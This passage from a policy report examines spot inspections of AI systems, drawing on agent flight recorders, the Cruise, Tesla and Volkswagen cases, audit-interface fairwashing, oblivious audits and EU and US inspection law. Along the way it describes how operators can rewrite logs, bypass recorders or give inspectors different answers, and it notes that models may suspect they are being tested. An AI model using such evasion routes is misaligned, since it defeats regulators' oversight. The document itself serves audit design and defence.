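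A company that controls the whole log can still get around the chain by recalculating every fingerprint after the change. The sequence 084, 882, 681 is as consistent as the original. But if the company had sent 980 to an outsider when it made the third entry, the inspector could compare it with 681 and know that someone had rewritten the log. The outsider needs to keep only the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing useful about the applicants. The labour inspectorate is the obvious outsider for a hiring program.

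Lodging fingerprints protects only the entries made before the latest fingerprint. A company that lodges one each evening can rewrite that day's entries until then.

### Two recorders for AI agents

Two systems published in 2026 apply this method to AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one that records each action from proposal to outcome, including which safety rules the software checked, whether a person approved the action, what actually ran and what changed. The system leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces differ between providers and a provider's contract may forbid logging them.

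The recorder chains the events and groups them into batches of, for example, 100. It hashes the fingerprints in each batch in pairs, then pairs and hashes the results until one fingerprint remains. It combines that fingerprint with the previous batch's and posts the result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. To prove that an event belongs to a batch of 100, the company need only disclose about seven other fingerprints. The recorder can also encrypt each event with its own key, so an inspector could read the entries for three applicants without seeing the other 997.

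Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry referred to it, but batching detected those changes too. Neither method could detect a complete alternative history with its own consistent fingerprints. Comparing those fingerprints with the ones on the public ledger exposed it every time.

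The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, against 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Posting fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At the cheaper rate, a hiring program that handled a million applications a year would pay about $23. The program would take nearly an hour on average to fill a batch of 100, giving a dishonest operator roughly that long to rewrite an entry before its fingerprint was posted. A small employer might need months to fill a batch, so it should post fingerprints on a schedule instead.

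These measurements come almost entirely from simulated work; the only real data were 38 events from a coding agent. The blockchain is probably unnecessary for inspections. Its advantage is that two companies in a dispute don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that where the parties have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. A law could settle whom to trust by naming the inspectorate or such a service.

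The other system packages a whole agent run into one file, signs it, obtains a trusted timestamp and enters it in a log that only accepts additions. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports that the system's checks rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. The system can remove passwords and other secrets before an outsider sees the file, and attach a signed statement that it has done so. In testing, it removed all 14 kinds of planted credentials. An inspector is supposed to be able to verify the file with standard tools, but no independent party had tried this by September.

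NovaFabric's main measured drawback is its speed. In a trial with 314 machines in ten regions, it lost no records but accepted at most 61.6 requests a second, no matter how heavy the load. The slowest 1 percent of requests took about 27 seconds or more. These limits would not affect one employer's hiring program, but they might affect a provider with thousands of customers.

Most logs an officer would find today have no such protection. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools that companies use to trace their agents, and none offered cryptographic evidence of tampering. Even when a log is protected, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false file, and no later check will detect it. Tachographs have a similar weakness, because they sign whatever data their motion sensors send.

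### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain shows that someone altered an entry but can't reveal that an event was never recorded. If the program sends some applications through a route that bypasses the recorder, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Numbering the entries doesn't expose the omission, because the recorder numbers only what it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals.

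A recorder can miss events even when no one has tampered with it. NovaFabric captured every model call that its tests expected, and every tool call made through a common connection standard. But across ten test scenarios it captured, on average, only about 65 percent of the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced, because it does not yet record some types of event. An officer who found no record of a file being changed, for example, would need to know whether the recorder could have captured that change.

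One possible remedy is to send every action through a gateway on protected hardware, which can prove to an outsider what software it is running. The inspector could then check that the gateway was running the published version and that no one had switched it off or modified it. This would make the recorder harder, but not impossible, to bypass. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this remedy to future work.

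Receipts may be more practical. Whenever an agent deals with another party, that party signs a short statement of what it received and when. A job website could sign for each application it forwarded to the hiring program, and an email service for each rejection it sent. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention ProofTrail, a project that provides proofs for receipts of an agent's tool calls, but do not test it.

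The inspector would look up a random sample of receipts in the log, and any receipt without an entry would reveal an omission. If the log left out 5 percent of rejections, 60 receipts would reveal at least one omission about 95 percent of the time. The inspector has to get the receipts from the website or the email service, because an employer that leaves out an entry can also withhold the receipt. A job website owned by the hiring program's provider would be an unreliable source of receipts. Anything that happens entirely inside the program, such as the calculation of a score, would also have no receipt.

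### Cruise's account of its crash

A complete, unaltered recording is of little use to an official who sees only part of it. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

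The next day, a Cruise employee phoned an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport in the state. He told her that the car had stopped immediately on impact and left out the dragging, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). He did not offer to share any video either, according to a declaration filed with the commission (2023). The commission asked for the footage on 5 October and received the full video on 19 October. On 24 October, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video.

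Cruise had also given California's DMV incomplete footage at first, according to the department's letter to the company, which The Drive describes in *California suspends Cruise robotaxi operations over risk to public safety*. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes a video call between Cruise and the federal regulator, NHTSA, on the morning after the crash. Cruise employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show the video, but technical difficulties kept the part showing the dragging from playing. Later that day, Cruise gave NHTSA a copy that showed it. But Cruise omitted the dragging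 from its written report and did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash.

NHTSA had the complete video on 3 October, while DMV staff were still looking for a longer version on 11 October. The state could have learned what happened from NHTSA, without waiting for Cruise. Agencies that share evidence are harder to mislead, because a company has to give all of them the same incomplete account.

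A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that the company had not intended to mislead, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. But in a later federal agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The California penalty was $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024).

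California's rule against misleading the commission doesn't require intent, and leaving out an essential fact is enough to break it. The same rule would be useful for AI inspections, because it is much easier for an officer to show that a log or video was incomplete than to show what an employee was thinking when he handed it over.

### Tesla's missing crash data

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, and then two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries. The best evidence of what Autopilot had detected was a "snapshot" of data that the car compiled after the crash and sent to Tesla.

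Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla maintained throughout that it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the snapshot from one of the units, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) concludes that Tesla "possessed the snapshot package on its servers all along".

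Tesla admitted this but called it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. It had searched its servers using two identifiers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had not sent the file. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and trying to delete it. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the judge did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it.

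In 2019, about two months after the crash, a highway patrol investigator took the car's control units to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied what he could onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician had worked on the unit that runs the central screen, but the snapshot was on the other one. The car had also marked its own copy of the snapshot for deletion once Tesla confirmed receipt, as was standard.

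The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At the 62 miles per hour reported by Insurance Journal (2026), the car would cover 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned the driver, while Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and awarded $243 million against it. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Insurance Journal expected Tesla to appeal.

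Whether or not the failure was deliberate, the police investigator relied on the manufacturer to read the device and to say whether another copy existed, and he had no way to check what it told him. A law could require a vehicle to notify a regulator whenever it uploads crash data, giving the time, the length of any video and a fingerprint of each file. The investigator would then have known that the snapshot existed, and California's officials would have known that their video was too short. The notice wouldn't disclose the files' contents, so the objection that it would reveal trade secrets would be weak.

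Field officials can also secure the device before the company works on it. The family got the snapshot only because the control units had stayed in police storage for five years and an independent expert could read a copy. The expert told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access so much that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. Officials therefore need a way to read this kind of evidence as well as the right to seize the device.

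### Volkswagen and the road test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation describing software that used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to recognise an official emissions test. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but the software cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

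Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Their 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, though both had met the standard in the laboratory. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment and routes could not explain the result.

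The researchers compared the official test with ordinary use, and did not have to read any software. The difference was large enough to start an investigation, but not to establish the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. It admitted the deception more than a year after the study, when regulators would not approve its next models.

### The official interface and the ordinary service

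For an AI system, the equivalent of the laboratory test is an official interface that the provider runs for inspectors. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who uses only such an interface can't detect a manipulation that meets the standard. The provider sees the questions and knows what the auditor will measure. If any set of answers would pass, the provider can give those answers and keep them consistent with one another, so they look exactly like a fair system's answers. The auditor learns only that the interface complies, and asking more questions through it doesn't reveal whether the service does too.

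A few altered answers can mislead an inspector. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that, with 400 questions split equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point.

According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta, the owner of Facebook, tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, instead of filtering out scams systematically, which gave a false impression of compliance. The library was open to everyone, but Meta could clean up the results the regulators would see because their searches were predictable.

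Comparing official answers with those that ordinary users get is the remedy closest to the road test. Suppose a provider's official interface gives a different answer from the public service for 2.5 percent of applications. If an inspector picks one official answer at random and submits the same application as an ordinary user, there is a 97.5 percent chance that the answers match. The chance that 100 such comparisons all match is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8 percent, so the inspector has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one difference. With 150 comparisons, that chance rises to about 98 percent.

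Comparing answers from two routes works only if the answers are repeatable, meaning that the same version always gives the same application the same answer. If an honest program changes its answer on 1 percent of repeats, 100 comparisons will produce at least one difference about 63 percent of the time. The inspector would first have to measure that variation by submitting some applications twice through the same route, then check whether answers differ more often between routes. The inspector should also submit both sets of applications on the same day, because an ordinary software update between them could look like deception.

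The comparison also depends on the provider not recognising the inspector's ordinary applications. If it identified one in five of them and answered those as it had on the official interface, the chance of finding a difference in 100 comparisons would fall from 92 to about 87 percent. If it did this for all of them, the inspector would never find a difference.

The official interface and the public form may not accept the same inputs. The interface might have a field for the applicant's sex, while the form has only a name. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues guessed the sex from the first name and allowed for errors in the guesses, which were right 94.2 percent of the time for French names. In a simulated audit of a model that predicts income, they detected manipulation 70 percent of the time when 127 of 750 queries were cross-checks. They had no access to a real company's official interface.

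The inspector also has to find out independently how often the matching fails. If the company supplied this figure, it could claim a high error rate, and the inspector would then dismiss real differences as matching errors. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that a company that supplies the figure could always hide the manipulation this way.

An inspector can also detect manipulation by using test cases with known answers. If a provider changes its answers to look fair, some of the new answers will probably be wrong, and too many errors on the known cases will reveal the manipulation. This method, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose in their 2025 work on prior knowledge, depends on keeping the test cases secret.

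The inspector must also choose how many errors to tolerate. No hiring program agrees with recruiters on every CV, so a strict limit may lead to accusations against honest providers, but a loose one leaves room to hide discrimination. Once an inspectorate sends private cases to a provider, the provider has seen them, and replacing them is expensive.

### Hiding which answers count

In August 2026 Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues proposed an "oblivious" audit, in which the provider doesn't know which of its answers the inspector will look at. The inspector and the provider first agree on a large set of test cases, such as 2,000 CVs. The provider runs them all through its program and sends the inspector a fingerprint of all the answers, so that the provider can't change them later. The inspector then retrieves the answers for 400 randomly chosen CVs without revealing which ones.

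This last step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one item in a database without the database's owner learning which one. Suppose the database contains the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1. To read the third, the inspector sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. The provider multiplies each answer by the corresponding encrypted number and adds the results, which gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. It can do this without decrypting anything, and only the inspector can decrypt the total.

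One retrieval query to a 128-kilobyte database, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond. The provider does not have to modify its program, and the inspector sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

Since a dishonest provider can't alter only the 400 answers that count, it has to make the whole set look fair. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample may look less fair than the full set. The inspector includes some check questions whose true answers are already known, for example from the public service. The more answers the provider alters, the more likely it is to alter one of those.

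Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for models trained on three datasets, assuming that the company wanted to hide half of its unfairness and have an 80 percent chance of passing. On a dataset used to predict reoffending, an audit with 50 check questions caught the company hiding a racial gap 90 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for an ordinary audit. The rate roughly doubled in many of the other settings but often stayed low. For a hate speech dataset in which the smaller language group made up 8 percent of the cases, the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

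The gain depends heavily on how cautious a cheating provider is. A provider willing to accept about an even chance of passing would need to alter roughly 10 answers out of 2,000 to hide a one-point gap, the same proportion as 2 out of 400. Each check question would then be no more likely to catch it than in an ordinary audit. The improvement is that the provider would fail about half the time, which may be enough to deter it if the penalty for failing is severe.

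The provider still knows all 2,000 CVs, and it could treat them more fairly than it treats real applicants. The method therefore works best alongside comparisons with the public service, which also supply the check questions. It also requires the provider to process a large agreed set in advance, so it suits a scheduled audit better than a surprise visit.

### Systems that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but an AI model may come to suspect one without anyone intending it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. So even if an honest provider gives inspectors exactly the system its customers use, the result could be misleading.

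A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, and a program that only scores CVs has fewer ways to change its behaviour than an agent does. But the less an inspection resembles normal use, the less an inspector can learn from it about normal use. For example, almost anyone would suspect a test if a new account submitted 300 flawless CVs in 20 minutes.

An officer could instead draw real applications at random from the log, resubmit them among the day's ordinary traffic, and compare the new scores with the logged ones. The program produced the logged scores when no inspector was involved, and nobody could have adjusted them for the visit if the employer had already lodged fingerprints of those scores with the inspectorate. If the version is the same and the program normally gives the same application the same score each time, a difference would suggest that it treats inspections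 differently. Matching scores would be reassuring, but only about applications that reached the log.

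## Whether inspectors have the powers and staff, and whether short inspections work

An officer who wants to resubmit an employer's old job applications and compare the scores needs access to the premises and the system's log. In the European Union, product authorities now have that right on paper. In the United States, most employers could probably insist on a warrant or a subpoena first.

### What European officials may do

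In the EU, inspectors' powers come from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs checks on ordinary products such as toys and machinery after they reach the market. Article 74 of the AI Act applies this regulation to AI systems and to everyone the Act regulates (European Commission, *Article 74*). That includes deployers, so an authority's right to enter business premises covers the office of an employer that uses an AI system as well as that of the software company.

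Article 14(4) of the regulation lists the powers that every member state must give its market surveillance authorities. They may inspect without notice, enter any premises a company uses for business, and demand documents, technical data and access to embedded software, wherever the company keeps them. They may acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them to learn how they work. If they find a violation, they can impose penalties and order the company to correct it. If the company doesn't comply, they can restrict or withdraw the product.

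These powers resemble a truck inspector's, but they work more slowly. A member state may require its authority to get a court's approval first or to act through another public body. Before ordering a correction, the authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. A faulty hiring program would therefore usually keep ranking applicants for another two weeks, whereas a truck inspector takes a truck with two bad brakes off the road immediately.

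Article 74 lets officials use two of their powers remotely: unannounced inspection and acquiring samples. This suits a hiring program, since the model isn't in the employer's office. An authority could buy a subscription under a cover identity and test the program from its own offices. Sending an invented application to a real employer may not count as acquiring a sample, so a country that wanted its inspectors to do that might need a separate law, like Belgium's on mystery calls.

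Providers of high-risk systems must also give the authorities full access to their documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authorities' task requires. An authority can obtain source code only if it gives reasons for the request, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has either exhausted the checks it can make with the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Neither rule mentions a model's weights, although an expert could usually learn more from them than from the code. An authority that wanted the weights might have to argue that they fall under its general power to demand technical data.

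The law firm CMS doubts that most authorities could do much with source code, which may be enormous, change continuously and be too hard for them to interpret. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives an example of a body with these powers: the occupational safety division of a regional agency in northern Finland. This division is close to a labour inspectorate. But the figure of 2,000 looks like a count of bodies that check products of every kind, and each country decides which of them will deal with hiring software.

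| Power | Could an officer with no AI training use it? | Use on a hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visit | Yes | Open the log with the employer and put questions to the managers named in it |
| Demand for documents and data | In part | Compare version numbers and dates, and send the technical file to an expert |
| Sample under a cover identity | Yes, with a prepared set of CVs | Buy a subscription and run the set |
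| Access to training and test data | No | Look for past decisions that penalised career gaps |
| Source code | No | Find out how the program combines its scores |
| Reverse engineering | No | Work out which features of a CV change the score |

The officer can therefore use the powers that matter most in a short visit, but has nothing to enforce until December 2027, when the logging duties for hiring programs begin.

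### Inspections by the AI Office

The July 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office inspection powers in a new Article 75a. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to *AI Act Documents*, on a website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. The Office can inspect remotely or on site. The institute's *Article 75a* shows that officials may enter a company's business premises in the Union, examine and copy records, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms and records while the inspection lasts. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

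If national law requires court authorisation for the visit, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but is not allowed to review whether the inspection is necessary.

The Office can also order a company to retain data. For software, this power may be more useful than the right to seal a room, because a program that keeps records for only 30 days will otherwise delete another day's evidence every day.

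Article 75a covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms or search engines. The European Commission's *Article 75* excludes some systems from the first category, including those related to products under other EU safety laws, those used in critical infrastructure, and those provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. The Office has authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group of companies.

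Suppose an employer uses a hiring program from a company that trained its own model. The AI Office supervises the software company, and a national authority supervises the employer. If an inspector finds a fault in the employer's log that points to the software company, the inspector can have the national authority ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the software company had rented another firm's model, the national authority would supervise both the software company and the employer. It could ask the Office for information about the model, which the Office must supply within 30 days. A software company can replace its model several times in either period, so the inspector should copy the log on the first day.

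Unlike a roadside spot inspection of a truck, an Article 75a inspection requires the Office to notify the national authority beforehand and tell the provider what it is investigating. The Office may bring outside experts. It can also ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf, so a local officer could secure the records while specialists in Brussels study them. Some procedural rules are unfinished. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, comments on a draft that covers time limits and access to the case file.

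### Warrants in the United States

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. Inspectors can get one by showing that they chose the workplace under a neutral general plan, even without evidence of a violation there, and a judge can issue it without alerting the employer. A labour inspector with a random list of employers could probably meet that standard.

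Truck inspectors don't need a warrant, because courts treat trucking as a closely regulated industry. The test comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard in Brooklyn. Police officers asked the owner for his licence and for his record of the vehicles he held. He had neither, so they searched the yard and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

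1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. The regulation would not work if inspectors had to get warrants.
3. The statute does the work of a warrant. It tells owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it limits the officers' discretion over time, place and scope.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made it harder to extend the rule to new industries. A city ordinance let police read a hotel's guest register on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The majority also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. It said the Court had put only four industries in that class: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It reasoned that hotels posed no comparable risk to the public, and that their licensing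 and sanitary rules were too much like those for other businesses.

Trucking isn't among the four, but appeals courts have long included it. In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit relied on this to uphold the rule that requires electronic logging devices. An association of independent truckers and two drivers had argued that the devices amounted to an unconstitutional search. The court replied that even if they did amount to a search, it was reasonable because trucking is so heavily regulated.

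A company that runs driverless trucks would almost certainly fall under the same rule. AI deployers in general probably would not, because the warehouses, hospitals, banks and schools that use AI don't form a single industry. An employer who ranks applicants with software is subject to the same discrimination laws as one who reads every CV, and after *Patel*, general laws of that kind are not enough to bring a business under the rule. Congress could pass a detailed inspection statute for hiring software, which would help with the third *Burger* condition but would not give hiring the long history of close supervision that liquor and firearms have. The argument for an exception is stronger where an AI system controls something dangerous, such as the ventilation of a mine, but inspectors can often enter such places already. American spot inspections of AI would be easiest to start in industries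 where officers already inspect without warrants.

Elsewhere an inspector would need consent, a warrant or a subpoena that the employer can challenge. The resulting delay need not give the employer a chance to alter its log. Under *Patel*, officers who suspect tampering can guard a hotel's register until a hearing, and an order to preserve a log would give similar protection. If the employer had already lodged fingerprints of the log with the inspectorate, it could not rewrite the entries undetected, even over several weeks. Testing from outside may avoid these requirements altogether, since an inspector who applies through a public form sees only what the employer sends to any applicant.

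### What New York City's reviewers missed

New York City has enforced a law on hiring algorithms since July 2023, so its record is better evidence about staffing than any plan. Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, or how it scores them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

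In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Nobody has proved that these are violations, and one company may account for several. Even if half of them turned out not to be violations, the department would have missed most of the rest.

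The state's auditors worked from the same companies' published audits, so better access does not explain the difference. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" but didn't use it. It acknowledged that it had limited technical skill in-house (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026), but it didn't consult the city's technology office about possible violations. The state found problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits.

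Some of those checks need a statistician, but anyone can see whether an employer has posted a summary and whether the audit is more than a year old. The New York case therefore supports giving officers written criteria and making sure they use them, as truck inspectors use the brake rule. It is much weaker evidence that only specialists can do the work.

The choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the reviews. The 32 names came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that identified employers with published audits, so an employer that used a tool and published nothing could not appear on the list, however plainly it was breaking the law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the same law by Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The other 373 weren't necessarily violating the law, since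 it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does. Nobody can check that decision from a website, but an officer in the personnel department could ask which program ranks the applicants and watch a manager use it.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the state's auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer. Routing calls correctly would help only the few applicants who suspect that something went wrong.

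The department blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. The second refusal matters more, because a programme of spot inspections would be such a process.

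The city has since put more resources into the department. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more funding and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who treats algorithmic decisions as a priority. As recently as June, however, Protect Borrowers, an advocacy group that wants stronger enforcement, found in its *NYC Compendium Holding Corporations Accountable for Worker Abuses* (2026) that the city's worker protection agencies rarely had the means to enforce the law and had backlogs of months or years. Neither gives the number of people who work on Local Law 144.

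### Who would inspect in Europe

EU law requires member states to give their authorities enough competent staff, and the states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities for the AI Act. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). An undated version of the list, in the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, also has eight entries, three of them marked as awaiting a final national decision. The eight include communications regulators, a cybersecurity agency, a consumer protection body and a data protection commission. None is a labour inspectorate, although a contact point need not be the body that visits employers.

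Progress since then has been uneven. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not appointed its supervisor in early August. But the ADAPT Centre's undated survey, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, lists only 6.6 percent of the jurisdictions it mapped, including Bulgaria and Iceland, as having pending or undefined arrangements. Most countries may therefore have a plan that they had not yet notified to the Commission, or that the Commission had not yet listed.

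The most quoted staff figure is 36, which Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives as the size of the AI Office unit that evaluates general-purpose models. These specialists examine models from the leading laboratories and would not visit employers, so the figure is of little use in judging capacity for field inspection. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that in October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. There appears to be no public count of the officials across the EU who could check an AI system at a deployer's premises.

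A country might not need many new inspectors for the checks themselves. If a labour inspectorate that already makes 50,000 visits a year added a 20-minute AI check to each, the checks would take about 16,700 hours, or the work of about ten full-time officers at 1,600 hours a year. Following up on the findings would take more staff. If one check in ten led to two days of further work, the inspectorate would need another 50 people, some of them specialists. A budget that covered only the visits would leave nobody with time to investigate the suspected problems.

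### Workplace inspections and injuries

The best evidence that inspections prevent harm comes from factories and workshops. Such evidence is hard to obtain because inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened. Injuries at these places tend to fall back towards their normal level anyway, so a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the fall to the inspection.

In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used the fact that California's safety agency had chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. They matched 409 companies that received a random inspection between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar companies that had been eligible but not picked. Injury rates at the inspected companies fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent, saving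 roughly $355,000 per company over five years. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

Federal inspections had a similar effect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used another programme with random selection and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. It also calculated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where visits were expected to help most. That calculation required years of injury records, which no inspectorate has for AI.

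Penalties seem to matter a great deal. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) studied Pennsylvania manufacturers and found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19 to 24 percent a year over the following two years. They found no such effect for inspections without penalties, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees. The study was not randomised, and companies that received penalties probably had more to correct. Still, the findings give reason to doubt that inspections without penalties would achieve much. California's police notices to driverless car companies have the same weakness because they carry no set penalty.

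### Truck inspections and crashes

FMCSA has estimated that roadside inspections and traffic enforcement prevented more than 14,000 crashes and saved 472 lives in 2012. Officers did about 3.5 million inspections a year at that time, so this is roughly one crash prevented for every 250 inspections, which would be an excellent result for inspections that each take an officer half an hour.

The estimate is much less reliable than the California result. It comes from a model that assigns each violation officers found a probability of contributing to a crash. Nobody compared inspected trucks with similar uninspected ones. If the assumed probabilities are twice the true ones, that part of the estimate is also twice as high as it should be. Inspections might also deter violations on trucks that officers never stop, but this effect is even harder to measure.

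The evidence on electronic logging devices is more worrying for AI recorders. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small carriers, which mostly had to install the devices when the mandate began, with large ones that mostly had them already. Among the small carriers, violations of the driving-hours limits, which officers could check using the devices, fell sharply, but crashes did not visibly decrease. Their drivers committed more unsafe driving offences, such as speeding, apparently to cover the same distance in fewer hours.

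More inspections don't always help much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a random group of factories. Those factories complied only slightly better than the rest. The regulator mostly punished extreme polluters, and its officials were already good at choosing which factories to visit, so the extra random visits led to few penalties.

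*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013) reports another Gujarat experiment by the same researchers, which is directly relevant to laws such as New York City's, where the employer picks and pays the auditor. In half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Field officials could recheck a sample of AI bias audits using a prepared set of CVs.

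### Whether the results would carry over to AI

California's safety inspectors could see an unguarded saw and knew that such saws cut people's hands, but an officer who finds a nine-second review in a hiring program's log can't be nearly as sure that it harmed an applicant. The logging devices show what can happen when what an officer can measure is only loosely related to the harm. AI inspections are therefore most likely to work where the violation is the harm or very close to it, for example when a program rejects plainly qualified applicants because they uploaded photographs of their CVs.

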